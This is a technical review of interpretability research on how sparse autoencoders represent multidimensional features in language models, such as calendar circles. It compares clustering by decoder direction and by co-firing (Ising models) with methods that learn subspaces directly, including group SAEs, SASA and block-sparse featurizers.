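Engels and colleagues also argue that clusters formed with a threshold T span approximately T-orthogonal subspaces, as their version of the superposition hypothesis requires. A threshold of 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee. For example, a direction outside a cluster could have a cosine similarity of 0.49 with each of four perpendicular directions inside it, and 98% of its length would lie within the cluster's span. The clusters are therefore candidates for separate features, but they may still overlap.

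### The circles and the cone

In both models, the circles followed the order of the calendar. In the Mistral circles, tokens for "weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. If the model represented the days with seven unrelated detectors, we would have no reason to expect "weekend" to fall between Saturday and Sunday.

The decoder directions can explain why the first principal component tracks intensity and the circle appears in the next two. Each reconstructed point is a sum of these directions with non-negative weights. If all the directions in a cluster partly point the same way, a stronger activation moves the point further in that shared direction and proportionally further from the centre of the circle. Across many tokens, the points fill a cone, with weak activations near the tip and strong ones on a wide ring. A plot of the second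 and third components shows the cone viewed along its axis, so radius represents intensity and angle represents the day.

A component shared by all seven directions also affects which similarity thresholds keep them in one cluster. If each direction's component along a common axis is as long as its component in the plane, the similarity of neighbouring days rises from 0.62 to 0.81, and even Monday and Thursday have a slightly positive similarity of 0.05. In an idealised cone with intensities spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the common axis becomes the first principal component only if the shared component is at least 1.4 times as long as the one in the plane, which gives neighbouring days a similarity of at least 0.87. A ring whose first component shows intensity should therefore stay in one cluster at a stricter threshold than the flat heptagon would.

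A cone with a strong shared direction should also be easier to find than a flat ring. Eric Michaud, a co-author of the circles paper, wrote that the 500 GPT-2 clusters they plotted were the top half by average cosine similarity. A flat, evenly spaced heptagon has an average of −0.17 over all pairs, which would probably put it near the bottom of that ranking. If each vector also has a shared component as long as its component in the plane, the average rises to 0.42. The inspection therefore favoured such cones, and any flatter rings are more likely to be in the half that wasn't plotted.

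Michaud listed twelve of the 500 clusters as possibly interesting. Besides the calendar clusters, they included numbers ordered by value and the hyphen in number ranges, ordered by the first number. Another contained amounts of money, where one component seemed to track dollars and another cents. Several looked like a single axis with two ends, such as "left" and "right", "long" and "short", or Republican and Democrat. These hardly need more than one dimension, so fewer than twelve of the clusters are candidates for multidimensional features.

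### Ranking the clusters automatically

Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters to see whether the indices could replace visual inspection. Each cluster's score was its average separability index multiplied by one minus its average mixture index. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so a researcher who looked at only the top 30 clusters would have found every circle that was found by visually inspecting 500.

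The ranking depends on how one combines the two indices. Engels and colleagues also ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two positions. The weekdays and years barely moved, to 8th and 12th, but the months dropped to 105th. Someone who read only the top 100 clusters by this second score would have missed the months. This suggests using the scores to decide which clusters to look at first rather than to discard any.

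Several clusters without an obvious meaning also score well. The eleven highest-ranked include one for the token "such" and one for "B". When Engels and colleagues coloured the points in these clusters by the next token, they saw some grouping that the current token did not explain. The clusters may therefore represent the model's predictions about what follows, but this is a tentative reading of a plot.

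### Clustering by density and by shared subspace

Another family of methods looks for regions where many directions lie close together. HDBSCAN, a widely used example, groups the points in these regions and leaves the rest unassigned. It also does not require the number of clusters in advance. Both properties are useful if only a few groups among tens of thousands of latents have any structure.

*Calendar feature geometry* applied HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of its second-largest SAE after compressing them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. HDBSCAN found a cluster of latents for individual years, and the cluster's first two principal components closely matched those of year latents chosen by hand. It did not recover the weekdays or the months, and most of the clusters had no interpretable components. This may be because density-based clustering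 needs enough points to detect a dense region, and even the largest SAE had only ten weekday latents. The researchers had also spent very little time refining the approach.

The same work shows that the result depends on which latents are in the cluster. Few latents were active on just one year. Most covered a range of years, or a pattern such as the starts and ends of decades. PCA on the single-year latents for 1900 to 2020 gave an uninformative plot. When the researchers added the latents that covered several years, the years appeared in order around a curve. A clustering method that keeps only the most specific latents could therefore miss a feature's shape.

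Cosine thresholds and density methods group directions that lie close together, but directions in the same plane can also be perpendicular or opposite. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore groups decoder directions by shared subspace. The method resembles k-means clustering, except that each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre, and each direction joins the subspace that fits it best. For example, it could put the four directions at the ends of two perpendicular axes into one cluster, whereas a cosine threshold of 0.5 would put each in its own cluster.

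Levinson applied this method to an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, looking for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A model that tracks the probabilities of three hidden alternatives could represent them as a position inside a triangle, where each corner means certainty in one alternative. The search produced 13 candidate clusters, each with 4 to 26 latents. For comparison, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes, and only three of these passed the same geometric screen.

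A triangle can also appear when each latent covers its own part of some region and position inside the triangle has no further meaning, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on points near the corners, in the interior or both, and none of the random groups did. The control is useful but small, since there were only three random groups, and two of them were larger than any real candidate (the three had 17, 47 and 51 latents). For one of the strongest clusters, Levinson concedes that the coordinates may predict well simply because they combine several overlapping distinctions.

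### Does superposition explain the arrangement?

The search works because similar decoder directions have related meanings. Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain this, because if similarity between two directions is only unwanted interference, any other nearly orthogonal arrangement should work just as well.

Mendel imagines an SAE with perfect reconstruction and an accurate description of every latent. Someone given only those descriptions could build a second activation space in which the same latents are active on the same tokens but have random directions. The descriptions would still be accurate, but the weekdays would no longer form a circle. Mendel considers the calendar order of the seven weekday directions more important than their high similarity or shared subspace. A list of the cosine similarities between every pair of latents would supply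 the missing order, since it fixes the arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, but such a list is about as hard to understand as the decoder matrix itself.

In reply, Michaud agreed with Mendel that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal features is wrong, but they disagreed about how common structures like the circles are. Mendel expected them to be the rule. Michaud reported that most clusters had no obviously interesting geometry, and that in Mistral only the weekdays and months stood out among about 2,000 clusters. He added that the method might be too limited, the models or SAEs too small, or the geometry not visible in PCA plots. Mendel had also worried that researchers were primed to notice circles because they already knew about them from modular addition. This makes it hard to treat the circles they found as a fair sample of the shapes that exist.

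Later evidence supports the point on which they agreed. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recorded which latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE were active within the same stretches of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They grouped the latents by these records alone and compared the result with a grouping by cosine similarity. The two groupings agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations. This figure depends on the number of latents as well as the strength of the relation, so it rules out a random arrangement but doesn't show that the match is close. The groups are also very broad. One contains latents for code and mathematics, and another those for ordinary English prose. The result is evidence that the placement of directions carries meaning, but it does not settle how many small, ordered shapes there are.

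### The low yield

Engels and colleagues found five clear circles in about 2,500 plots, covering three calendar-related subjects. They offer four possible explanations for finding so few. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions. Their clustering may be too weak to find some features. Or there may not be many such features.

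The clusters for "such" and "B" may fit the first explanation, since a researcher who expects calendar features would not know what to look for in them. The second explanation would be hard to detect with this method because the plots and indices examine only two components at a time.

HDBSCAN missed weekdays and months in GPT-2 that spectral clustering found one layer earlier, which is direct evidence of weak clustering. Michaud wrote that the team had also tried grouping latents by how often they are active together, but found no interesting clusters. Engels and colleagues still propose combining this measure with cosine similarity, for example by taking the larger of the two. The search also covered only one layer of each model and left about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 700 Mistral clusters uninspected.

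Measurements on the decoder directions themselves give some support to the fourth explanation. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the same GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs again and counted how many principal components capture 80% of the variation in each cluster of more than three directions. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. They take this as a sign that several latents often share a low-dimensional structure. But mutually perpendicular directions, which share no such structure, would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5 if PCA subtracts the mean, as it normally does. The median Mistral ratio is only slightly above that range, while seven directions in a plane would have a ratio of 3.5.

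Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by measuring how similar each decoder direction is to its nearest neighbour. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few latents had a near-duplicate. Some SAEs contained between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, all of these latents were inactive across more than 250 million tokens, so they could not have been helping to cover a curve. This makes it unlikely that hundreds of latents tile a single feature, but it doesn't rule out coarser rings like the weekdays, where the similarity between neighbours may be no higher than 0.62.

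A larger SAE would not necessarily find more multidimensional features. Michaud and colleagues modelled an SAE that can keep slowly lowering its loss by adding latents to one very common curved feature. In one such simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features because most of its latents went to the curved one. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments with varying intensity suggest that real SAEs may not. If they do, the rarer multidimensional features would have no latents, and clustering decoder directions could not recover them.

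## Grouping latents by when they fire

Clustering by cosine similarity misses a feature whose latents point in different directions, such as two perpendicular latents that span the plane of a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that latents that cover separate parts of a manifold need not have similar directions either. If three latents cover separate parts of a circle and their directions are 120° apart, every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5.

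A method that uses only the decoder cannot distinguish the perpendicular pair, which spans the circle's plane, from two unrelated latents, because any two directions span some plane. The subspace clustering that Levinson used has the same limit, because it can only recognise a subspace that contains more directions than it has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by their activity, putting two together if the state of one affects how likely the other is to be active.

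### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few feature manifolds. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. Its embedding dimension k is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2, while a helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 3.

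An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of about k latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. For the weekday circle, the same few latents would be active throughout the week, and only their strengths would change from day to day. An SAE tiles a manifold if it uses many more than k latents, with different ones for different parts of the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch with little overlap, as when each weekday has its own latent. In dilution, several latents are active at every point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so no group of about k latents can reconstruct all of it.

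Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if k of the decoder directions exactly span the manifold's subspace, the SAE's reconstruction error is low, and any two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, where k = 2, that limit is 1/3. Neighbouring weekday latents, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, would exceed it. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that can give latents negative values. Latents in a real SAE cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions.

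The number of latents that may be active at once also matters. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound for a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional subspace. If at most m latents are active at a time, with m less than d, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − m)/m)

where t is the distance of the points from the origin and ε is the largest error allowed. Take a circle with one active latent per point. To bring every point within 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, and to bring it within 1% takes 315. Once m reaches d, the pressure disappears. Two directions for each dimension, one for each end of an axis, then reach every point exactly with at most d of them active.

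Dalili and Mahdavi saw a similar change in SAEs trained on synthetic features. They counted how many latents supplied 90% of each feature's reconstruction, measured by squared length. For 16-dimensional features, the count was about 32 when the SAE could use 64 latents per input, and 647 when it could use only 32 latents. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8. The counts near 8 and 32 match two latents per dimension.

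### A benchmark with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the three regimes in synthetic data. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They placed the 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled them so that no shape would dominate the training loss. To make each data point, they chose a few shapes at random (four in the test set), picked a position on each, summed the positions and added a little noise.

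They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latent values for each input and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 512 latents, and the number kept ranged from 3 to 25 across SAEs. For each shape, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose decoder direction explained the most remaining variation, then measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed the shape.

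Small groups did best when the SAE kept about four latents per input. With fewer, each latent helped represent many unrelated shapes, and with many more, redundant latents were active at every point (dilution).

The peak occurs at four active latents, fewer than the shapes' geometry would suggest. The eight kinds of shape have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so four of them together need about ten dimensions. Four active latents allow only one per shape, which is too few to reconstruct most shapes exactly, so the peak is the best of several partial reconstructions. The grouping method described below worked best with more active latents, about 8 to 16 per input, and decoding through the groups it found reproduced all eight kinds of shape.

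The benchmark also omits variation in intensity. All points on a synthetic circle lie at the same distance from its centre, and Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs tile circles heavily only when this distance is constant.

### Llama 3.1 8B

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To obtain known manifolds, the researchers wrote prompts that vary one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations formed a circle for weekdays, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours.

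Bhalla and colleagues repeated the greedy selection on these manifolds. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

Individual latents often covered overlapping stretches of a manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. Of the latents for calendar years, many tracked the final digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others indicated the decade. A latent that responds to 1953, 1963 and 1973 covers several separate pieces of the helix, so a description of that latent alone would not reveal that it belongs to a curve.

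Different SAEs divided the same manifold in different ways. Their decoder directions matched poorly, but their latent values on points from one manifold were strongly aligned. The geometry therefore seems more stable than the individual latents, which could partly explain why SAEs tend to learn different latents from one training run to the next.

The evidence for dilution is good but not conclusive. The weekday prompts also vary the time of day, so some of the extra latents may represent the time rather than a redundant copy of the weekday. Averaging could also hide a few manifolds that the SAEs do capture. Still, the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B shows a similar pattern. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 of its latents that respond to month names, and the twelve that contributed most to the month representation supplied only 28% of the group's total activation.

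### Whether larger SAEs add more tiles

Michaud and colleagues derived their warning that a larger SAE may spend its extra latents on one common manifold by treating training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. Suppose feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. The best division minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

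with the nᵢ adding up to N. They assume that frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α), and that each feature's loss falls with its number of latents as n^−β. If β is larger than α, additional tiles soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

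Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on synthetic spheres with six to eight dimensions and a fixed radius. When intensity varied, tiling with more than two latents per dimension didn't help. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 by how often each was active. The curves had slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these curves give a negative α. That is outside the range their derivation covers and on the harmless side of the threshold. They had warned that tiling itself could distort this estimate.

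The analysis also assumes that training finds the best division. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 200 training runs on synthetic one-dimensional features, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 true directions. Even in the best of ten settings, only 3.6% of the directions had a close match.

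Tiling was modest in one production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten covered this curve. Usually about two were active at a time, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. Together, the ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, although some split according to line width. Ten latents for six dimensions is close to two per dimension, far from the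 runaway tiling that Michaud and colleagues feared.

### The Ising model

To recover such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to networks of neurons. It uses only whether each latent is active. For every token, let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is silent. The probability of a whole pattern of active and silent latents is then

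p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the first sum runs over latents and the second over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, so a rare latent has a strongly negative field. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the dependence between latents i and j that the fields and the other couplings leave unexplained.

The effect of a coupling is easiest to see in the odds that one latent is active, given the state of all the others:

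log odds = 2hᵢ + 2(Jᵢ₁s₁ + Jᵢ₂s₂ + Jᵢ₃s₃ + …)

When latent j goes from silent to active, sⱼ rises by 2 and the log odds that latent i is active rise by 4Jᵢⱼ. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by 7.4. If the coupling is zero, the two latents are independent once the state of every other latent is known.

This separates direct from indirect dependence. Suppose a "travel" latent is active on 10% of tokens. When it is active, a "hotel" latent and a "beach" latent are each active 20% of the time, independently of each other. Otherwise, each is active 0.1% of the time. The hotel and beach latents then fire together about nine times as often as expected from their overall frequencies. A simple count of coincidences would link them, but in the Ising model each has a positive coupling to the travel latent and zero coupling to the other.

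An exact fit would require a sum over every possible pattern, which is infeasible for 32,768 latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead use a standard approximation that predicts the state of each latent from the states of all the others, much like fitting a separate logistic regression for each latent. A penalty removes couplings that the data do not clearly support. They then apply Louvain community detection, an algorithm that divides a network into groups with strong internal links, to the absolute values of the couplings. They run PCA on the latent values within each group and look for a sharp drop in the variance explained after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

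Bhalla and colleagues use the absolute values of the couplings because the sign depends on the regime. Couplings are positive when a manifold is captured, since the whole group is active together, and negative when it is shattered, since an active latent rules out the others. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. They summarise a group by averaging the signs of its couplings, which gives +1 for perfect capture and −1 for perfect shattering.

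The boundary between shattering and dilution depends on an arbitrary threshold. Suppose seven latents form a ring, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative couplings between all other pairs. The average sign is (7 − 14)/21, or −0.33. For ten latents in a row, as in the character-count example, it is (9 − 36)/45, or −0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would classify the ring as diluted and the row as shattered, although the latents overlap in the same way.

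Mutual exclusion is also common among unrelated latents. A latent for "Monday" and one for "banana" will never be active together if each responds only to its own word. The Ising couplings can still distinguish this pair from Monday and Tuesday if the SAE has another latent that is active on every weekday, as the largest GPT-2 SAE in the calendar study did. When that shared latent is active, Monday and Tuesday are both plausible, so the model needs a negative coupling between them to make it unlikely that both are active. "Banana" is already unlikely in that case, so its latent doesn't need a negative coupling with Monday. Without a shared latent, the couplings may not separate the weekdays from the rest of the vocabulary.

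Interpreting a zero coupling as independence also requires every pattern to have some chance of occurring. A TopK SAE violates this condition because it activates a fixed number of latents on each input. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number per input across a batch.

### How much text the method needs

Suppose two latents are each active on 1 token in 1,000. If they are independent, both will be active on 1 token in a million. A sample of one million tokens would then contain one coincidence on average, with a 37% chance of containing none, so a count of zero is little evidence that the latents exclude each other. In 500 million tokens, the expected number is 500, and a count of zero would be strong evidence that they do.

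This rate is realistic for the SAE in the Llama study, which had 32,768 latents and activated 64 per token on average, so the mean latent was active on 1 token in 512. Those latents form 537 million pairs. If every latent had a rate of 1 in 1,000, three million tokens would reduce the chance of a misleading zero for a single pair to 5%. A researcher searching all the pairs would need about 23 million tokens to expect fewer than one misleading zero in twenty such searches. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need 2.3 billion. The real requirements are higher because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples.

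Less text is needed if another latent is active on all seven days of the week. At the same rate of 1 token in 1,000 for each day, one million tokens would contain about 7,000 on which this latent fires. If the Monday and Tuesday latents fired independently within those tokens, they would fire together about 143 times, so a count of zero would stand out.

Positive dependence is much easier to detect than negative dependence. If two latents are each active on 1 token in 1,000 and share only a tenth of those tokens, they fire together 100 times per million tokens, compared with once expected by chance. With limited text, an analysis of co-firing will therefore find captured and diluted manifolds before shattered ones.

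Ordinary correlation also barely reflects mutual exclusion between rarely active latents. Two latents that are each active on 1 token in 1,000 and never coincide have a correlation of only −0.001, while two that always coincide have a correlation of 1. More text makes the small negative value more precise but no larger, so it will still have almost no effect on clustering that uses correlation as its measure of similarity. In the Gemma 2 study by Li and colleagues, the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on-off variables, still gave the best match between co-firing groups and decoder directions. Those groups contained latents that are active in the same passages, so they did not depend on mutual exclusion.

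### Five measures of similarity compared

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures: the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance. They used labels to choose the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), then checked which measures gave high similarity between latents from the same manifold. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities gave the clearest groups, while decoder cosine similarity and correlation failed to recover them.

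The test involved only nine latents, and only nine of the 36 pairs were within a manifold. The choice of latents may also have biased the test against cosine similarity. If the researchers chose the top three with the greedy procedure they used elsewhere in the study, each choice removed that latent's direction from what remained to be explained. A second latent with nearly the same direction would then explain little and probably be passed over, leaving a set with unusually low cosine similarities.

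The conditional probabilities did about as well as the Ising model, which takes much more computation. This suggests that latents from the same manifold were often active together, because the latents of a shattered manifold would have conditional probabilities near zero. The comparison supports grouping these nine latents by when they fire rather than by direction, but it hardly tests the Ising model's main advantage, detecting mutual exclusion.

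### The manifolds it recovered

When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to the whole Llama SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already identified with labelled prompts. It also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which orders scientific text by how much measurement error and imprecision it involves. A researcher using labels would have had to think of this concept first to find it.

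The new manifold is still a hypothesis about what the model represents. The researchers steered Llama between the centroids of known values for temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays, but not for uncertainty. They also describe recovery after training as possible but unreliable. Their theory predicts clear groups under capture and shattering but blurred groups under dilution, which is where they place current SAEs. The PCA check is meant to compensate for this blurring.

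Earlier work shows why such a check matters. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) grouped latents by co-occurrence in SAEs trained on whole-text embeddings of scientific papers. The groups showed no manifolds or irreducible features when plotted with the method of Engels and colleagues. The plots contained straight lines of documents on which only one latent in the group was active, as expected for a mixture of one-dimensional features.

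A group can also have real statistical structure without contributing to the model's performance. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) adapted the Ising method to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Xu switched off each candidate group and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size. Four groups in two ordinary models passed this test, one of them weakly. In OLMo 1B, switching off ten heads reduced accuracy on natural text from 28% to 10%. A fifth group came from OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Its statistical signal was three standard deviations above that of random partitions, yet the model's predictions improved when Xu switched it off. Attention heads are not latents, but any group that researchers select only for co-firing could fail in the same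 way.

### Choosing between direction and activity

Cosine clustering needs only the SAE's weights and treats rare latents the same as common ones. It is a reasonable first choice when text is scarce or when a researcher expects a cone, in which all the latents share a direction. It found the weekday and month circles in two models, and Li and colleagues showed that direction and activity agree far more than chance would predict. Bhalla and colleagues' claim that decoder geometry carries no privileged information about manifolds is therefore too strong as a general rule, although it holds for a captured manifold with perpendicular directions.

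Grouping by activity is the better choice when the latents are common, the text sample is large, and the feature may have latents that point in very different directions. SAE width also matters. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members were active together more often than expected by chance. These clusters were smaller and less common in wider SAEs. In a wide SAE, a search for positive dependence may therefore find little, and a search for mutual exclusion needs a lot of text.

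When it is practical to run both methods, they are best used as separate sources of candidates, because one may find a manifold that the other misses. Goodfire notes that regrouping latents with an Ising model takes extra computation after training, and has since developed a replacement for the SAE that learns groups of directions during training.

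## Learning subspaces or regions directly

Clustering and co-firing analysis both start from an SAE trained with each direction as a separate unit. Several newer methods instead learn units that are themselves subspaces or regions of activation space, as Bhalla and colleagues recommend. Ideally, such a method would learn the weekday circle as a single unit.

### Group SAEs

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes an early attempt by one of the researchers behind the circles paper, working with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They kept the ordinary SAE but divided its latents into groups of equal size and changed the sparsity penalty. The loss became

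‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + ‖z₃‖ + …)

where z₁ is now the list of latent values in group 1, and ‖z₁‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two latents active at strength 1 add 2 to the bracket if they belong to different groups, but only 1.41 if they share a group. Training should therefore favour groups whose latents are active together.

The team first used synthetic data with 1,600 circles (strictly, ellipses) in random planes of a 200-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of random points on about 16 of them. Two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, found the planes, but the larger one used about twice as many directions per plane. Group SAEs with groups of two did not fix this splitting. Each group found the plane of one circle, but its two latents learned the same direction. Duplication lowers the penalty because an activation of 1 split evenly between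 two identical latents has a norm of only 0.71. An extra penalty on similar directions made the two latents perpendicular, but several groups still covered each plane, a problem the team never solved.

Requiring latents to be nonnegative probably explains part of the failure. Under this constraint, two perpendicular latents can represent only the quarter of the plane between them. Two such groups pointing in opposite directions can cover the whole plane, but half of the points need one latent from each group and incur a penalty of up to 1.41 per unit of radius. With four groups, one for each quarter, the penalty is 1 per unit of radius everywhere. The loss is therefore lower with four groups, although a circle should need only one.

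On layer 7 of GPT-2, the group SAE reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary SAE of equal sparsity. In many groups, the two latents were active on largely the same tokens. Some of the planes seemed interpretable, but none had very interesting structure, and clustering an ordinary SAE might have found them too.

The team also checked the calendar circles. When they rebuilt activations on month names from the 25 most active latents, a circle appeared in the third and fourth principal components for both kinds of SAE. Latents in the group SAE were often active on several neighbouring months, while those in the ordinary SAE mostly responded to a single month. About half of the group SAE's 25 latents shared a group with another of the 25. But both SAEs needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes, so the group SAE had not put either circle into a single group.

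Fixed groups cause another difficulty because the penalty rewards a good group once it exists but doesn't pull related latents from different groups together. When the researchers shuffled the latents of a trained synthetic model and resumed training, the correct groups did not re-form. Success is also hard to measure, since a group of related latents could be one multidimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional ones.

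### Groups with signed coordinates

Dalili and Mahdavi let the values in a group be negative, so that two coordinates can cover a whole plane. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) has K groups of r coordinates each. Group g computes

p_g = E_g x

and the network keeps only the s groups with the longest p_g. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Σ D_g p_g

where the sum runs over the groups it kept. Training minimises

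‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖∗

averaged over activations. The second term adds up the singular values of each group's map from input to output, which discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. Individual coordinates inside an active group carry no penalty, so tiling a circle with extra directions brings no saving. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the data contain one feature spread evenly over a sphere, and λ is small enough, every global minimum uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace. The proof does not cover activations that contain several features at once, which is the usual case in a language model.

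The SASA model for GPT-2 had 4,096 groups of six coordinates, with 20 groups active per token. The three kinds of SAE compared with it also had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 latents active per token. The most relevant test selected units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and used those units' values to predict which member the text named. Across ten families, accuracy was 86.2% with one SASA group and 68.9% with up to six latents from the best SAE. Raising the limit from six directions to 24 shrank the gap from 17 points to 8, so much of the missing information was in the SAE but spread over more latents.

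SASA reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately than the best SAE. On a scale where 100% means that GPT-2 predicts text as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, and 0% means as badly as with the activations set to zero, SASA scored 98.7% and the best SAE 99.7%. Verbal descriptions also predicted the activity of groups less well (83.2%) than the activity of latents (86.3 to 88.4%), perhaps because one group covers several related values.

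The rank of a group does not reliably indicate the dimension of its feature. In a synthetic test with groups of ten coordinates, penalizing singular values lowered the average effective rank of groups that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the true dimension of 1.

In Mistral 7B, the month centroids within one SASA group form a complete ring in calendar order. This is the clearest case of a learned group recovering a known circle in a language model. However, the group does not hold everything about months, since eight groups responded selectively to month names and the two main ones supplied 67% of the eight groups' combined activity. The ring published for GPT-2 is much weaker evidence, because Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear map from six coordinates to evenly spaced calendar targets. With only twelve months, such a map would explain about 55% of the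 targets' variance on average even if the centroids were random.

They also intervened on Mistral with prompts that repeat a sentence and stop just before the month's second mention. Removing the best month group's subspace at the first mention cut the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%, while removing the second-best group's subspace barely changed it. For weekdays, removing the best group's subspace cut the total from 90% to 45%. The subspace matters for producing a month, but a total over all twelve months can't show whether position on the ring determines which month the model produces.

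### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, present three closely related models, which they call block-sparse featurizers. All three add up the contributions of a few active blocks, each with its own decoder directions and signed coordinates. The simplest keeps the k longest blocks, much like SASA without the penalty on singular values. The Grassmannian version makes the directions within a block orthonormal and reuses them as the encoder, apart from one learned scale. The group lasso version replaces the coordinates z of each block with

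max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0) z

This sets short blocks to zero and shortens the others without changing their direction. On a weekday circle centred on the origin, it would reduce the intensity but not change which day is represented.

Fel and colleagues derive the approach by assuming that each block is absent with some fixed probability and is otherwise equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. Under this assumption, the most probable reconstruction minimises the squared error plus a constant for every active block. The penalty does not depend on where a point lies inside its block.

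A test on sums of known shapes selected the block that best predicted each shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. The test favours the featurizers because the data fit their assumptions and a single SAE latent cannot reconstruct a circle. A cluster of SAE latents would have been a stronger baseline.

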